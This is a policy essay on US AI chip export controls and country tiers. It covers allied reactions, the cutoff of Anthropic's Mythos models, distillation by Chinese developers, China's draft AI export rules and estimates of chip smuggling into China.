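The government's order did not mention the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that at least some of the roughly 200 organizations in the program kept access to it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not among them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that the agency would soon join, but according to Techzine, it had received only an invitation when the order came. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners. The New Indian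 Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that Brussels had been negotiating for access.

An EU agency is hard to place in any ranking of countries. ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, serves all the EU's governments, but the diffusion rule had split those governments between two tiers.

### How allies responded

Many European politicians took the cutoff as proof that Washington could switch off technology they relied on. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, calls the cutoff the first effective use of an American "kill switch". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign AI, from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders of the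 Dutch far right. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the administration had set back its own program to export American AI.

A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputed that the order was aimed at Europe. According to the commentary, officials were worried about the models' safety and used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available. The order applied to foreigners because export law does, but Americans also lost access to the models.

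This is the better explanation of what happened on June 12. It fits the last four days of the episode less well, when more than 100 American organizations had Mythos 5 back and allied governments were still waiting. Those governments had reason to worry regardless of the motive, since a hospital or bank that loses a system overnight has the same problem. The US government has continued to get new versions early. On November 30, verified American public-sector security teams got Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

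### Open models soon catch up

None of these restrictions applies to a model that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. A user in Iran who cannot open an account with Anthropic can run Kimi instead, given enough chips. For general abilities, a company's country list therefore sets such users back by about three months.

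Raschka compared open models only with those on public sale, so restricted models have a longer lead than that comparison shows. The gap also depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

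Restricting such a model therefore mostly gives the organizations that have it time to repair their software before attackers get something similar. If Epoch AI's estimate held for Mythos Preview, an open model of similar hacking ability would have been due in October or November 2026. Japan, which got access in early June, would have had four or five months to make repairs before then. ENISA didn't get access until September, and the delay would have left it only a month or two.

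### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires only accounts, which the developer can open in a country where the stronger model is offered. The developer never obtains the stronger model's weights, so the 2025 weights control would not have prevented distillation.

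In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Sources disagree about how much training on American models' answers has helped China. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The longer gap in cybersecurity is consistent with the official's view, because American companies restrict or block their models' strongest hacking abilities,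 which leaves fewer answers to copy. But the two estimates of the gap come from different researchers using different tests, and Chinese developers may simply have put less effort into hacking skills.

Distillation gives companies a reason to prefer short lists of approved users to long lists of approved countries. A developer trying to distill a model can spread its questions over many ordinary-looking accounts when a service has millions of customers, but a large, unexplained volume of questions would be much easier to notice among 200 organizations that Anthropic has checked.

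### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

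The draft appears to sort technologies rather than countries. Chinese law on technology exports generally works this way, with a catalogue that determines whether each technology is prohibited, restricted or free to export, whatever the destination. Officials can still favor some countries when deciding individual applications, so an unpublished ranking of countries could develop in practice.

Like the American weights control of 2025, the Chinese draft does not restrict the use of models over the internet. It is stricter about open models, because it would require a simplified license for new releases that involve listed technology, while the American rule exempted all published weights. This could matter a great deal outside China. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models on public sale. If China stopped its companies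 from publishing their best models, the gap between open and closed models would double, and American restrictions on who may use the closed ones would be effective for twice as long.

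## What happens when an ally is put in the wrong tier?

A government that ranks other countries can err by giving easy access to a country through which technology then leaks, or by restricting one that would have kept the technology safe. Officials sometimes discover the first error because chips turn up where they shouldn't be. They may never discover the second, because a country that couldn't buy the chips had no chance to show how well it would protect them.

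### How likely must a leak be?

Let L be the cost of wrongly trusting a country, C the cost of wrongly restricting one, and p the probability of serious diversion if the country gets easy access. Easy access then has an expected cost of p × L. Restriction has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only if the country was safe. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

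If a leak is 20 times as harmful as an unfair restriction, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. Other ratios give very different thresholds.

| Cost of a leak compared with an unfair restriction | Restrict if the probability of serious diversion exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 1% |

With a 5 percent threshold, most restricted countries will be innocent. If officials restrict 21 countries that each have a 1-in-21 chance of serious diversion, they should expect to restrict 20 of them wrongly. Those 20 governments would each have a fair complaint, even though the policy made sense by its own standards.

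Nobody has measured L or C for AI chips, so people who agree about Poland's customs service can still disagree about Poland's tier. Harithas allows that Washington may think AI as capable as people is only two or three years away, in which case it could be acceptable to offend tier 2 countries. Someone who expects leaked chips to help China only slightly would need much more evidence before restricting an ally.

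The formula also assumes that restriction stops every leak. If it stops only half, the benefit falls by half, and the 5 percent threshold rises to about 9 percent. Officials also have options between the two extremes, such as fast licenses or a list of approved companies, which can prevent some leaks while losing less goodwill than full restriction.

A more serious omission is that allies react to their rank. An offended government may pass on fewer tips about smugglers, which makes chip leaks more likely, while a worried one may hire more inspectors. Banks and cloud companies may also treat a low rank as a warning, because they know less than BIS about smuggling in a given country. A low rank can then hurt a country even if it never wanted more chips than the rules allowed.

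### Poland's complaint was mostly about status

In January 2025, Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy digital affairs minister, said Poland was using less than 10 percent of its new limit, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). That is fewer than 5,000 of the 49,900 H100s allowed. He expected no harm to Polish AI that year or the next, but called the limit a long-term problem.

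The political reaction was much stronger than one would expect from those numbers. On January 15, two days after the announcement, Digital Affairs Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said that Washington had not informed Poland beforehand. He said the decision showed that the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally" (PAP, *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*, 2025). A deputy foreign minister raised the matter with the American ambassador the same day, and the American side agreed to hold consultations.

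On January 27, Poland's professional society for information technology (PTI) wrote to the US embassy to ask that Poland be placed in the first category, to confirm its role as a close ally. PTI's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025) cited the American soldiers in Poland, Polish purchases of American weapons and Polish service in Afghanistan and Iraq. Small Wars Journal (2025) found the Polish reaction surprising given such close military ties, and concluded that the cause was probably not a disagreement about defense.

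A country's tier can affect investment as well as national pride. The Polish government was trying to attract investment in large AI data centers, and investors choosing between Warsaw and Berlin could see that Poland was in a lower tier than Germany.

### A border inside the single market

The rule put 10 EU members in tier 1 and 17 in tier 2. On January 13, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, posted on the Lithuanian foreign ministry's website, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Members of the European Parliament made the same objection before a debate on February 11. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls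 of AI chips* (2025), they also feared that the tiers would jeopardize the EU's common approach to AI.

This objection was partly about fairness, but it also exposed a practical weakness in the rule. Goods cross borders inside the EU without customs checks, and most dual-use goods need no license to do so. American law would still have applied to a chip shipped from Berlin to Warsaw, but with no customs officer to stop it, BIS would have had to rely on the companies involved.

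Portugal had more to lose commercially. The EU was planning AI "gigafactories", publicly supported data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and Portugal's allocation was half what one would need. ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* describes the cap as a handicap for a Portuguese bid, especially since Spain, France and Italy had no such limit. A country can therefore be at a disadvantage when its neighbors rank higher, even if its own allocation looks generous.

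Tier 2 members also had a reason to negotiate alone, because the first country to move up would gain an advantage over the others. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reports that the Commission tried to collect comments for a single response and asked governments to keep it informed of bilateral talks. ECO News reported in *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal’s chip purchases* that Washington might reconsider Portugal's position, but that the country's closeness to China was a problem.

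### Protest and changed behavior

A government gives up very little by complaining, so complaints are weak evidence that a tier assignment has damaged an alliance. Stronger evidence would be a government buying from another supplier, withdrawing cooperation or rewriting its laws. Few governments did any of these in the four months between the diffusion rule's publication and BIS's decision not to enforce it.

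The Swiss government hired the American law firm Akin Gump to lobby for full access to the chips. Economics Minister Guy Parmelin called the country's exclusion difficult to understand, according to Swissinfo. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* adds that the contract reportedly also covered lobbying against a 31 percent American tariff on Swiss goods.

On April 2, 2025, Switzerland introduced new controls on exports of advanced technology to match those of its main trading partners, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025). A tier system is meant to produce this kind of alignment, but the diffusion rule did not prompt the Swiss change, which the government had ordered on December 13, 2024, a month before the tiers existed.

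Israel changed its behavior, but not entirely as BIS would have wanted. The head of the Defense Ministry's AI branch told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the ministry had begun speeding up purchases before the rule took effect, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. The limit had been announced four months in advance, which gave buyers time to stock up. The official also thought the restrictions would make Israel less independent in defense.

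Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* reports that in January Israel's Economy Ministry said it was also developing legislation to meet American standards. The tier seems to have revived an old request, since Washington had been asking for rules against technology leaks to China since 2021 and an earlier Israeli government had fallen before completing them. But Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was also seeking an exemption directly from American officials, and said in February, "They plan doing it." If a leader expects to get an exemption, the ministries have less reason to finish the law.

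India said the least in public. Officials told reporters on January 16 that they were "evaluating the impact", according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). The government planned to raise its concerns with Washington through an existing technology partnership run by the two countries' national security advisers, as Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission?* explains. India's national AI program aimed for just over 10,000 chips, about a fifth of the country's allocation, so India had time. A year later it joined Pax Silica, so its tier 2 rank did no lasting harm to that part of the relationship.

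In a May 2025 statement quoted by Kharon, BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries, an unusual admission from the agency that wrote it. The statement is weaker as evidence, because BIS had new political leaders who wanted to discredit their predecessors' policy, and the damage was hypothetical. The reversal also came so soon that nobody learned what allies would have done after two or three years of limits.

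### Singapore, from trusted partner to diversion risk

Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to sign the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025. Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, called it the kind of "trusted node" Washington wanted for its AI supply chains, citing its governance, credible regulators, logistics and data centers (Ang, 2025, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*). Eleven months later, BIS named Singapore as a diversion risk.

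Most of the change can be traced to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Ang reports allegations that it used subsidiaries in the region to pass more than $7.5 billion of chip shipments to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Harithas's figures imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so that sum would buy about 300,000 of them, six times what the diffusion rule allocated to a tier 2 country. Some of the business may have been rental, which was still legal then.

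The two governments give different accounts of how they handled the case. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (November 12, 2026), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that police and customs officers began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025, without a request from any other country. They suspected false declarations about server purchases. The ministry also complains that American agencies gave its investigators little help.

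On November 16, the day BIS announced the new rule, the US Commerce and Justice Departments published their own account of the Megaspeed investigation, which they said began in 2024 (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). In 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site together and interviewed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former top executive. Singapore's police found no offense at that stage but warned her, and Singapore later barred her from returning. The joint inspection shows the two countries cooperated at least once, but it doesn't settle whether the FBI ignored Singapore's requests for help with Super Micro, which were a large part of the complaint.

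Singapore and the US were already discussing the Megaspeed case when BIS announced the rule. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, was in Washington on November 12 and 13, and that both governments agreed to keep discussing the case. Teo said on November 16 that they would keep lines of communication open (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned four days before the announcement after reports about his ties to Alice Huang, and the scandal had put pressure on Washington to act.

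Singapore's official reply was restrained. In a joint statement quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two ministries said they were studying the rule and did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. They promised to act against anyone who broke Singapore's own laws, but the home affairs ministry had just repeated that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries".

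Twelve days after that statement, Singapore's position had changed. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in Canberra that Singapore was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). No government restricted in 2025 is known to have offered as much. The mechanism is only a plan so far, and the new rule may not be the main reason for it. The Megaspeed affair had embarrassed Singapore before BIS named it, and officials may have already discussed the mechanism in Washington.

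Whether BIS put Singapore in the wrong tier depends on whether the tier is supposed to measure leakage through a country's companies or the conduct of its government. If the Megaspeed allegations are true, a great deal of computing power leaked through companies based in Singapore, and a license requirement was reasonable. The label looks much less fair as a judgment of the government, because Singapore's police had opened their own investigation 21 months before BIS named the country.

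The label may also hurt Singapore more than the limits do. Harithas notes that Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, after projections that they could use 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, and has since allowed only modest growth. Singapore has little room for huge clusters, but thousands of foreign companies chose it for its reputation for clean business, which the label could damage.

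### The other four countries

Malaysia has much more computing capacity at stake than Portugal. Harithas cites projections that Malaysia's data centers would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was expected to lease 628 megawatts, about 18 percent of that. A restriction on Malaysia is therefore less likely to be a mistake than one on Portugal, but it would do more harm if it were.

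Putting an ally in the wrong tier would now hurt different companies. In 2025, Oracle, an American company, was at risk because its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the diffusion rule's limit for one country. Under the November 2026 rule, Oracle's suppliers only have to report their shipments, but YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate with a $4.3 billion Nvidia partnership, has no such exemption.

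Delays are expensive for a company like YTL, because operators borrow heavily to build data centers and have to repay the loans whether or not the chips arrive. Harithas expected such operators to lease their buildings to American cloud companies. An unfair restriction would then send much of the profit out of Malaysia, even though the data center stayed there.

Malaysia and Indonesia were already helping American investigators when BIS named them. Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided the local Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026 as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks without the expected processors, which suggests nobody had installed the chips there. Malaysia's trade ministry said on November 13 that it was checking whether chips brought into the country had since left it and, if so, whether they had left legally. These actions count in both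 governments' favor, but the new rule can't have caused them.

Indonesia responded to the rule by asking its data center industry about the likely effects. Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and would examine data centers more closely, because "we don't want to be a hub for transshipment". Washington wants this closer scrutiny, and the number of inspections over the next year will show how far Thailand keeps its promise.

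Brazil stands out because it is far from the Southeast Asian routes that worried investigators. The Brazilian company Scala Data Centers has proposed a 4,750-megawatt campus that would cost more than $90 billion. As a local operator, it now depends on licenses for its chips. A project like that needs lenders who believe the chips will arrive, so doubts about licensing could end it before BIS refuses any application.

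### When Japan downgraded South Korea

The best-documented case of a government downgrading a partner is Japan's treatment of South Korea. On July 4, 2019, Japan began requiring individual licenses for South Korean purchases of three materials used to make chips and displays: photoresist (a light-sensitive coating), hydrogen fluoride (used for etching and cleaning) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for screens). On August 28, it removed South Korea from its "white list" of 27 preferred destinations, the first time it had removed any country.

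Japan said that South Korea's controls on goods with conventional military uses were too weak, that the two governments had stopped holding regular talks about export controls, and that there had been unspecified improper cases. Many observers thought the real reason was a quarrel over history. In late 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during the Second World War. South Korea could not tell whether improving its export controls would get its old rank back.

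The direct damage was smaller than many people feared. South Korea bought more than 90 percent of its imported photoresist and polyimide from Japan and about 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride. But Japan approved licenses within weeks or months, and South Korean chip factories kept running.

How far South Korea could replace Japanese supplies depended heavily on the material. South Korean companies learned to make more of their own hydrogen fluoride, and imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $8 million in 2022. Photoresist was harder to replace. Japan's share of South Korean photoresist imports fell only from about 93 percent to 77 percent, and part of that drop came from the American company DuPont investing in production in South Korea. Japan had meant to change the paperwork for its exporters, but some of them lost most of their South Korean sales.

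Ordinary South Koreans also reacted to the insult by boycotting Japanese goods. Japanese beer exports to South Korea almost stopped in the autumn of 2019, and fewer than half as many South Koreans visited Japan that September as a year earlier. A formula that counted only delayed shipments would have left out these losses, because export licensing had nothing to do with beer or tourism.

The dispute then spread to defense. On August 22, 2019, South Korea announced that it would end the two countries' agreement to share military intelligence, including information about North Korean missiles. The United States objected strongly. South Korea suspended its decision on November 22, hours before the agreement would have expired, but the downgrade had put at risk the kind of cooperation that makes a country trustworthy.

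Japan lifted the limits on the three materials in March 2023 and restored South Korea to its preferred list that July, four years after removing it. Both steps came after a new South Korean president took office and his government proposed a way to settle the compensation dispute. Officials should allow for a similar delay in correcting a wrong classification. An ally that has qualified other suppliers in the meantime has little reason to switch back.

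### Do restricted countries turn to Chinese suppliers?

Polish industry experts warned in January 2025 that the diffusion rule could push countries toward Chinese chips, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). Oracle made a similar prediction about the world market. Oracle had money at stake, but the prediction is plausible because South Korea found other suppliers once Japan became unreliable.

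However, AI chips are much closer to photoresist than to hydrogen fluoride. Harithas reports that in early 2025 Huawei's Ascend 910B could perform 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about 990 trillion, so replacing one would have taken roughly three Ascends, and replacing a tier 2 country's whole allocation would have taken about 124,000 to 176,000. SemiAnalysis expected China to have made 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025. Ten such countries would have needed most of that supply, while Chinese companies were short of chips themselves.

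Buyers switching to Huawei would also have had to rewrite programs and retrain staff, because programmers have built much of their software around Nvidia's tools. They would have faced a legal risk too. In May 2025, BIS warned that even storing or servicing Huawei's Ascend chips could break its rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology without permission to make them. A Polish company that bought Ascends to avoid an American restriction could therefore still have violated American export rules.

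A reversal in Malaysia shows how strong these pressures are. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips in a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day.

India is a useful test case because it has the money and political independence to choose other suppliers. Bhandari (2026) finds in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that India still relies on Nvidia and Google processors. He expects India to avoid depending too heavily on the United States, but notes that Chinese firms are too busy meeting demand at home to sell much AI hardware to India. He also advises Washington to promise that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology that India has adopted.

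There is therefore little evidence that restricted countries switched to Chinese chips in 2025 or 2026. They could still switch later, because Huawei's chips are improving and the operators of data centers planned today may be buying chips into the 2030s.

Countries may also hedge in ways that chip sales don't capture. Harithas thought tier 2 countries might build a "Third Way", a more modest set of chips, models and data centers that would free them from both powers. They could also adopt open models, many of them Chinese, which they can use without anyone's permission. The American cutoff of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave Europeans another reason to consider such alternatives. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that digital sovereignty was still on the agenda when members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic in July. Building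 independent capacity takes years, so an alliance could weaken long before the change appeared in trade figures.

### Does pressure bring tighter controls?

Defenders of strict treatment can reply that it pushes countries to tighten their own controls. The Emirates' 2007 export control law and Malaysia's 2025 permit rule for AI chips both came while Washington was considering restrictions. Singapore's planned enforcement mechanism and Israel's unfinished legislation fit the same pattern. If strict treatment makes leaks less likely, it has a benefit that the simple formula leaves out.

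South Korea is the most complete example. Japan had complained that South Korea's controls on goods with conventional military uses were weak. South Korea fixed this within nine months by amending its trade law in March 2020 to strengthen those controls. It then enlarged the office that handled export controls.

Japan still waited another three years to restore South Korea's rank. South Korea revived a complaint at the World Trade Organization in June 2020, after Japan failed to respond to the reforms. Other countries will notice when an ally makes the requested change and gets nothing for it, and that ally will be harder to persuade next time.

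Pressure seems to work best with a specific demand and a credible reward. The November 2026 rule has neither, so Singapore is negotiating an enforcement mechanism without knowing whether it would be enough.

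## Does sorting countries into tiers keep advanced AI from rivals?

Allies might accept a low rank more readily if the ranking kept advanced AI from the countries Washington worries about, above all China. Success could mean that smugglers divert fewer chips, that restricted firms get less computing power overall, or that their AI models improve more slowly. Slowing the models is the real aim and the hardest effect to measure. Smuggling can fall without slowing them, for example if a Chinese developer stops smuggling chips and rents the same number in Malaysia.

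BIS never enforced the 2025 tiers, so their effects were never tested. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that they might do little to reduce worldwide chip shipments, because companies would build in tier 1 countries instead or leave tier 2 projects to the large American cloud companies. It did expect China to get fewer chips.

The November 2026 rule had been in force for only 16 days by December 5. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Sellers and customers reacted quickly, but delayed business may come back, and a Chinese firm that lost a contract may have found the computing power elsewhere. Most of the useful evidence therefore concerns leaks under the earlier controls.

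### What happens when smugglers move

A simple model shows why restricting one country may achieve less than officials expect:

diverted chips = sum over all countries of (chips shipped × share diverted)

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a trading hub where smugglers divert 10 percent of the chips, a trusted ally where they divert 1 percent, and the rest of the world.

| | No restriction | Hub blocked, smugglers give up | Hub blocked, half the smuggling moves |
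|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 200,000 × 10% = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted ally | 500,000 × 1% = 5,000 | 5,000 | 507,000 × 2.4% = about 12,000 |
| Everywhere else | 100,000 × 2% = 2,000 | 2,000 | 103,000 × 4.9% = about 5,000 |
| **Chips diverted** | **27,000** | **7,000** | **17,000** |

If every smuggler in the hub gives up, the restriction reduces diversion by 74 percent. If half of the smuggling moves elsewhere, the reduction is 37 percent, and if all of it moves, diversion doesn't fall at all. The hub's honest buyers lose 180,000 chips in every case. They lose nine chips for each one kept from diversion if the smugglers give up, and 18 if half of the smuggling moves.

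The ally's diversion rate more than doubles in the last column, although its customs service has not got worse. An agency that reviewed its list a year later might conclude that the ally had become less trustworthy, when the agency's own restriction had sent the smugglers there. Checks that halved the diversion rate in every country would do better in this example, with 13,500 chips diverted and no honest buyer blocked, but real inspections might not achieve that reduction.

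The total volume of smuggling is unknown, but smugglers have sent chips through countries that BIS treats very differently. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. For most of that period, sellers needed a license to ship such chips to Vietnam but not to Malaysia, and India was in BIS's closest group. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million, perhaps 450 chips, so they are evidence about routes rather than volume. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* also describes Taiwan, which was in tier 1, as a transit point in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

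None of this proves that a crackdown in one place caused smuggling in another. Observers who see such a link most often cite trade data from March 2025, the month after Singapore charged three men with server fraud. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia that month, up 366 percent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Smugglers may have moved from Singapore to Malaysia, but the increase could also be explained by Malaysia's rapid data center construction or by buyers everywhere stocking up before the diffusion rule's May deadline.

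### How many chips reached China?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an early public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The central figure was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. In mid-2024 *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25. *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. The model allowed for roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

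75 sellers × 1,600 chips = 120,000 chips

which is close to the published figure. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, where the top of the range is about 60 times the bottom.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended this method to 2025 and added a second one. For the second, Epoch AI listed the cases of diversion described by prosecutors and reporters, reduced the numbers to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and then raised them to allow for undetected smuggling. Its combined estimate was 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's own smuggling estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same unit, was somewhat lower.

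| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100 equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100 equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
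| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not all independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS model for its sales-based estimate. Only the estimate from diversion cases is largely separate, and it depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 percent, with 25 percent as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases put 130,000 H100 equivalents into China, the true total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 520,000 at 25 percent, and about 160,000 at 80 percent.

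Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 H100 equivalents to 480,000. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from smugglers switching to newer, faster ones. Export controls probably also contributed to the increase. In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell legally in China, and Chinese buyers lost their main legal source. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips over the next three months.

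Two later figures also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such gaps can have innocent causes, because importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they went first, but $3.2 billion is a large gap. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI reported a SemiAnalysis finding that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, or more computing power if many of the chips are newer. This total is within Epoch AI's range but well above its central figure, and it probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

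### The cases behind the numbers

Epoch AI's list of diversion cases ranges from one involving a college student and six A100s to others involving tens of thousands of chips each. The cases total about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of that computing power, so the public record depends heavily on two sets of allegations that no court has confirmed.

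US prosecutors brought the larger case in March 2026, against a co-founder of Super Micro and two colleagues. They allege that about $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company that had no capacity to store or use so many, and that most of them were then sent on to China. The indictment gives a specific value only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China in total, or up to about 141,000 H100 equivalents.

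Other prosecutions are much smaller. BISI describes a second American case from the same month, involving $170 million. In November 2026, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

These cases provide one good argument for country tiers. A front company in a country with no license requirement can place very large orders without explaining itself to BIS. If it has to apply for a license, an official can ask where it will put the servers, and a company with no data center would have difficulty answering.

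### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that strained relations between Singapore and Washington, shows how hard it is to settle even one case. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. But Nvidia inspected the company's sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

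The difference is 50,000 chips, mostly Blackwells, the generation after the H100. They would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s and be worth about $1.7 billion at manufacturers' prices. But chips that inspectors did not find could be in a warehouse or at a site nobody visited, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China. If none did, Epoch AI's total for all diversion cases would fall by about 40 percent.

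Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with American inspectors, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count that matched serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records would resolve much of the dispute if someone other than the company's lawyers could check it.

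The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports. Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws.

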